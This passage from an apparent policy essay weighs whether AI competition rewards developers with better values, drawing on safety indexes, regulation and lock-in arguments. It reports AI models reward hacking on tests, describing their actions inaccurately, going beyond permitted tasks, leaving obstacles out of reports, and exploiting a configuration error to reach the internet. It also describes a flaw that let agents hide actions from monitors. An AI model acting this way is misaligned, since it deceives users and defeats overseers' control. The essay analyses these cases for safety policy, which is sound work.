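| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also usually the top three developers in capability rankings in mid-2026. If safety and capability were unrelated, the chance of the same three out of nine developers leading both lists would be 1 in 84.

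The choice of companies may exaggerate this pattern. The index must include at least one European company, and Mistral is the only one. DeepSeek stayed in although it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute made its selection. These two have the lowest safety scores and were unlikely to make the next breakthrough, so including them provides little evidence about whether merit matters among the leaders.

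Of the two large shifts in business spending since 2025, one favoured Anthropic and the other OpenAI, which rank first and second for safety. The probability of one shift going to each of them would be 2.5% if all nine developers had equal chances each time, but 22% if only the three leaders had a chance. The safety scores also date from after the first shift began, so Anthropic's success may have helped pay for the safety work that earned its score.

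A correlation between numerical scores for safety and capability would need to be strong to count as evidence. With seven developers, it must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that far from zero, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. The threshold is about 0.67 with nine developers and 0.95 with four. A weaker correlation would not show that safety and capability are unrelated, because if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine developers would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

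The scores can still show how much it matters which developers compete, if we treat them as a measure of merit and assume that every developer in the race has the same chance of a breakthrough.

| Developers with a chance of the next breakthrough | Expected safety score |
|---|---|
| All nine | 1.27 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.32 |
| Those three and Meta | 2.07 |
| Those four and xAI | 1.78 |

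Restricting the race to the three leaders adds about one point to the expected score. Which of the three wins matters less, since their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.27. But low-scoring developers such as Meta and xAI can spend enough to join the race. If both are as likely to win as each of the leaders, the gain falls by about half.

These calculations are limited by the accuracy of the scores, which depend partly on what developers say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify individual companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its survey also have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts evidence they lacked for the other four companies. A secretive developer could therefore score poorly even if its models behave well.

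The index also mostly grades companies rather than their models' values. A good whistleblowing policy may help a company notice that its model lies, but it doesn't show how often the model lies. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba overall but below both on current harms.

That grade draws partly on safety benchmarks, which may also measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with their general capability. If a benchmark rewards knowledge or careful reading, a more capable model will look safer even if its priorities are no better. Comparing safety scores with capability would then partly mean comparing two measures of capability.

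Better values and breakthroughs could also go together without either causing the other, because a rich developer can afford both more computing power and a larger safety team.

### Independent tests of conduct

Some of these problems disappear if outsiders test the models directly. The safety company Gray Swan publishes results for many developers and keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

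iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and several open models were among the worst.

This fits a positive link between merit and capability, and it doesn't depend on what developers say about themselves. But a capable agent may cheat less because it can finish the work honestly. A fairer test of values would give every agent impossible tasks, so that all faced the same temptation to cheat.

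A developer's merit is also hard to reduce to one number. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Google did best on another test, of how often attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. In the four-developer example, the best developer might score 80 for one trait and 30 for another, and a sweep in its favour would spread both.

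### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because of the model's conduct. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

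The new model improved on an earlier weakness that OpenAI called laziness, but OpenAI shelved it over safety failures (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*). Usefulness and good conduct therefore did not simply rise together. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of safety and alignment that "there's a trade-off". The decision was also commercially awkward, because Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke.

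OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of complex professional work at a fraction of the cost. If customers agree, the delay won't have stopped OpenAI from starting another sweep.

It is less clear how far the model's conduct improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's safety report on the model. Most of its alignment results were similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release, but GPT-6.2 more often left known obstacles out of its reports to users, even though it had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test.

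Because OpenAI had planned the original release for October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. If businesses see one large sweep a year, which is the high estimate, the chance of a sweep in any seven-week period is about 13%. Such a delay therefore seldom decides who leads the market, although it can cost a developer sales.

In September, OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

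A failure of conduct and security slowed OpenAI down, as a positive link between values and breakthroughs would require. But the fact that OpenAI later resumed training is weak evidence that the danger had passed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a review in which two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

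Developers also lose time for reasons unrelated to bad values. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, and OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. The Future of Life Institute mentions both cases as signs of how powerful AI had become. Such orders fall on the most capable developers, which in 2026 also had the best safety scores.

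### When delays reward good values

Delaying releases favours good values only among developers that are willing to delay. If two developers apply the same standard, the one with the better-behaved model passes sooner. A developer without such a standard can release a badly behaved model at once and overtake both.

OpenAI's decision depended on its own management. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers. At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking breaches of the company's danger thresholds to release decisions. Grok 4.7 was on the market despite cheating in about half of Gray Swan's runs.

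An invented example shows both effects. Without safety testing, three developers would each need 12 months, on average, to produce a breakthrough. Two of them spend another month on tests and, if a model fails, two more months on repairs, while the third does neither.

| Developer | Merit | Chance of failing the tests | Average time per breakthrough | Chance of the next breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
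| Careful, with well-behaved models | 80 | 10% | 13.2 months | 33% |
| Careful, with badly behaved models | 60 | 60% | 14.2 months | 31% |
| Careless | 30 | no tests | 12 months | 36% |

The last column assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random at these average rates. Good conduct helps the first developer against the second, but the careless developer is ahead of both. Expected merit after a complete sweep is 55.7, compared with 56.7 if all three developers had equal chances.

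A loss of one point is small, and it would disappear if carelessness also caused delays. If half of the careless developer's projects ended in an accident that stopped its work for three months, its average time would rise to 13.5 months and expected merit would return to just under 57. Whether caution is an advantage then depends on how often careless developers have accidents and how long they stop afterwards.

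Research capacity could easily matter more than any of these delays. A developer that works twice as fast as its rivals has twice their chance of the next breakthrough. The sweeps will therefore favour whatever values well-funded developers happen to have, and if those values are bad, no plausible saving in testing time will compensate.

### What a strong link leaves to chance

Suppose developers with better values also tend to be more capable, and the most capable of four developers wins all AI use. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines how good the winner's values are likely to be.

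| Correlation between merit and capability | Winner's average merit, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the winner's merit is below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.51 | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 6% |

A correlation of 0.8 between values and breakthroughs is stronger than a study of nine developers would need for significance, but the winner's values would still be worse than the mean about one time in six. With a correlation of 1, this would happen only when all four developers' values are below the mean.

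Eicher's simulation of models with good and deceptive beliefs also examines how much chance remains when selection favours merit. The correlation in the simulation is between a belief's score on an alignment test and its true value to the world. This differs from the correlation between merit and breakthroughs because the simulation selects models for their test scores, but in both cases merit affects success only through something correlated with it.

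Eicher gives each model a fixed number of beliefs. A model's score F is roughly the average score of the beliefs that the test questions activate, and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. In the basic version, each new model is an exact copy of its parent. The population narrows until the surviving models share the same beliefs, which are then fixed. A harmful belief can become fixed by hitchhiking if the model that carried it scored high overall.

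If ρ is the correlation between score and true value (a different use of the symbol from the sweep rate), the expected fraction of deceptive beliefs at the start is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The figure is 25% when ρ = 0 and about 10% when ρ = 0.8. Eicher ran each setting 50 times with different random seeds, and even at ρ = 0.8, the populations varied in which deceptive beliefs became fixed. A good test therefore made deception rarer but did not make each outcome predictable.

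The average true value of the final beliefs rose from about −0.03 when ρ = 0 to 0.40 when ρ = 1, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Over the full range of correlations, merit thus had a much larger effect than chance, but results still varied somewhat between runs even when the test measured true value perfectly.

Stronger selection did not have the same benefit. When Eicher increased β, the populations settled much faster, but the final fraction of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. If this carries over to AI developers, fiercer competition would produce winners sooner without improving their values. Improving those values would require success to depend more closely on merit.

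Other versions of the simulation added tests that change over time and mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with new ones. Making the test a steadily better guide to true value lowered the fraction of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points compared with the baseline, but it lowered models' scores too. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, lowered average true value. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, the deceptive fraction fell by 8.7 points and true value rose, with no significant loss in score.

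The score in these experiments measures apparent alignment, so the results cannot show whether safety work slows capability research. They do suggest that a better test needs new variants to choose from. If a population only copies existing models, even a perfect test cannot select anything better than the best of them.

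## Ways to make the outcome depend more on merit

### Minimum standards

Governments can limit how bad the winner's values are, even though they can't choose who makes the next breakthrough. Suppose a law bars any model that scores below 50 for merit. In the four-developer example, the worst developer would have to improve from 30 to 50. If all four are equally likely to win, expected merit after a complete sweep rises from 55 to 60, and the standard deviation falls from 18 to about 12.

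If a standard raises the merit of the worst developer's values by 20 points, expected merit rises by 20 points multiplied by that developer's chance of innovating. The gain is 8 points if that chance is 40% and 2 points if it is 10%, so a standard helps most when competition favours the worst values.

The table compares this standard with other changes to the same four developers.

| Change | Expected merit | Standard deviation |
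|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 18 |
| Worst developer improves to 50 | 60 | 12 |
| Worst improves to 50, best slips to 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Each developer closes half its gap to the best | 67.5 | 9 |
| Best developer alone works at half speed | 51 | 16 |

A minimum standard achieves less if developers treat it as a target. If the best developer drops from 80 to 60 because the law requires only 50, expected merit is back at 55.

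Testing also takes time, but a law can impose that delay on everyone. Suppose the law made the careless developer in the earlier three-developer example run the same tests as its careful rivals, and it failed them 90% of the time. Its average time per breakthrough would rise from 12 months to 14.8, and expected merit would rise from 55.7 to 57.6. If fixing the failures also improved its values from 30 to 50, expected merit would reach 63.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from better models rather than the delay.

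### Information, pace and suppliers

Reliable information about models' conduct raises s, the strength of selection by users, if users want good conduct but can't recognise it by themselves. It can do harm when they want something else. For example, a public ranking of models by sycophancy would help people who want to avoid flattery, but it would also help people who like flattery choose the most sycophantic models.

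Less frequent breakthroughs give users' preferences longer to act between sweeps. When s equals ρ, preferred values with 20% of use have a 40% chance of winning the next complete sweep. Halving ρ raises this to 55%. But it also strengthens the effect of bad preferences. If an honest model with 20% of use is losing users to flattering rivals at the same rate, halving ρ cuts its chance of winning from 11% to 7%.

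A slowdown can help only if all the developers slow down together. If only the best of the four developers works at half speed, its chance of making the next breakthrough falls from 25% to 14%, and expected merit falls too. A joint slowdown leaves each developer's chance unchanged, but it postpones whatever good the breakthroughs would do.

Customers can reduce y, the size of a sweep, by using several suppliers. Suppose each customer commits half its work to its existing suppliers whatever happens. A breakthrough that would have taken 60% of rivals' use then takes 30%. In the four-developer example with equal chances, the typical fluctuation in average merit falls from about 12 points to 8. The expected value stays at 55, because the commitment limits the gains of good winners as much as those of bad ones. Under Gillespie's rule, users' preferences also count for more, because the threshold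 that s must exceed depends on y² and falls to a quarter of its previous value.

Using two suppliers means the customer has to keep two systems working. Having two contracts isn't enough, because a firm that can move all its work from one supplier to the other in an afternoon makes large sweeps easier.

### Separating values from capability

Developers could share methods for giving models good values while keeping their commercial advantages secret. If each of the four developers halved its gap with the best, expected merit would rise to 67.5, a larger gain than the minimum standard would bring. Which developer made a breakthrough would then matter less for the values that spread.

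Developers could also let customers adjust a model's values. A firm could then combine B's programming skill with A's honesty, so the skill could spread without B's obedience.

Both approaches weaken linkage, but they work equally well for bad values. A method that makes a model more honest can usually make it less honest by reversing the training target. If the Pentagon had been free to adjust Claude, it could have removed the limits on military use and kept the model instead of replacing Anthropic.

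Some legal limits apply whatever other values a developer gives a model. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has set a narrow minimum standard for conduct by banning AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban also covers a general-purpose tool that lacks adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes.

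### Laws and agreements in December 2026

The EU has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

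The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the basic duties of these developers as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training material. None of these duties requires a model to behave well. The EU has further rules for the riskiest models, but an open letter from civil society groups and researchers objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

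Enforcement had reached the stage of information requests. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal ones on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response.

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of AI developers. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. From 1 January 2028, they must pay for an annual audit and publish a redacted summary (National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). The audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The summaries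 should still help buyers, and National Law Review expects the new disclosures to change how businesses vet suppliers.

The maximum penalty in Illinois is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. At its October run rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 20 minutes. The EU's penalty of 3% of annual sales would cost a developer about 11 days of sales.

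A startup coalition called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers (Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026)). The revenue threshold exempts such firms for now, but a fast-growing startup could exceed it.

From 2029, California will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register and meet rules on independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers don't have to commission an audit, but that doing so may reduce their liability for harm. The governor has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

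Liability could also tie merit to innovation by making carelessness expensive. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If careless developers lost enough money or time to such cases, they would be less likely to make the next breakthrough.

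Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and no technical standards for the auditors to apply (Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The accord includes xAI, one of the lower-scoring developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, but not DeepSeek or Mistral, which scored lower still.

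### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could give buyers better information than an audit of procedures, because they can examine how a model behaves during training and internal use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

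OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developer and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. Under the terms described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

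Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

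The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two companies also run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A rule like California's, which bars auditors whose business interests could impair their objectivity, might exclude Accenture.

Users can select on merit only if the reports also let them compare AI companies. A thorough report on OpenAI alone doesn't help a user choose between OpenAI and Google. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may be able to apply the same tests to each.

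The companies' leaders presented embedded evaluators as the first step towards pacing AI development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. As of December 2026, there appears to be no binding agreement on pace. The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI, but the Commission's president has said discussions with the US Congress will take time.

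### The last sweep

A bad result is temporary as long as breakthroughs keep coming, because each new sweep reduces the influence of earlier ones. If breakthroughs stop changing what people use, the latest winner's values stay dominant.

One developer might pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up, perhaps by automating its own research. Its lead would then be permanent, but it could still change its models' values with every release. Those values would be permanent only if their persistence, h, also stayed close to 1.

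Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because each generation reinterprets its founders' wishes, whereas software can be copied exactly and the copies compared to find errors. The argument leaves open whether anyone would build such an institution.

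*What is lock-in* gives Riedel's definition, which says that values are locked in when a single highest authority, run by AI, has values that never change. The AI industry is far from this, since the lead in capability still passes from one developer to another every few months.

MacAskill also considers less extreme possibilities. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025), he expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, over how good the long-term future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, lists AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space among the possible causes.

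MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, but it is similar in size to the effect of a single large sweep in the draft model. Under Gillespie's rule, one sweep with y = 0.6 removes on average 36% of the uncertainty over which variant will eventually reach fixation.

The possibility of a last sweep makes early action more valuable. Suppose sweeps come once a year on average, and each has a 10% chance of being the last. A standard that takes effect in two years then has an 18% chance of arriving too late. If developers halved the pace of breakthroughs, that chance would fall to about 10%.

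These numbers are invented, and the case for permanent lock-in is disputed. Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century. He admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it (Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*). Riedel, whose informal notes he cited, later wrote the longer analysis with Finnveden and Shulman. The economist Robin Hanson accused MacAskill of mixing up separate ideas in an earlier account of value lock-in (Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to justify work on them now.

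### Who decides what counts as merit

Any measure that rewards merit needs someone to define merit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Legislators answered that capable audit firms already exist, but those firms would still need to know what to look for.

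Governments aren't neutral judges of AI values. If the Pentagon could have set the standard in early 2026, it might have required every developer to remove the limits on military use that led people to choose Claude.

Developers influence the standards too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. On the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New York (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). The framework may just be good preparation, but companies that help write a standard could define merit as what they already do.

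A common standard can also spread a mistake. Suppose each of four developers, working independently, has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious flaw. The chance that all four overlook it is one in 10,000. If they all rely on one standard that has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that all four overlook it is 10%. The average number of developers who overlook the flaw is the same in both cases, but under the common standard users are far more likely to have no alternative.

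These are reasons for caution, but if the market is left alone, people still judge which values AI should have, and they don't have to explain their choices to the public. Managers choose the values they train into a model, investors decide which developers can afford the next attempt, and a few large customers supply most of the revenue.

A minimum standard needs less agreement than an attempt to select the best values. One judge might score the four developers 80, 60, 50 and 30, and another might score them 50, 80, 60 and 30. They disagree about which developer is best, but both would accept a minimum that only the last one fails. Similarly, people who disagree about honesty, obedience and caution can still support the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent.

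Standards could cause the lock-in they are meant to prevent. A bad law binds the winner of every sweep until legislators repeal it, so it can outlast a bad winner, which loses influence at the next sweep. If AI systems enforced the law and resisted changes to it, its definition of merit might become permanent. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would let later voters correct the definition, but they could also weaken it.
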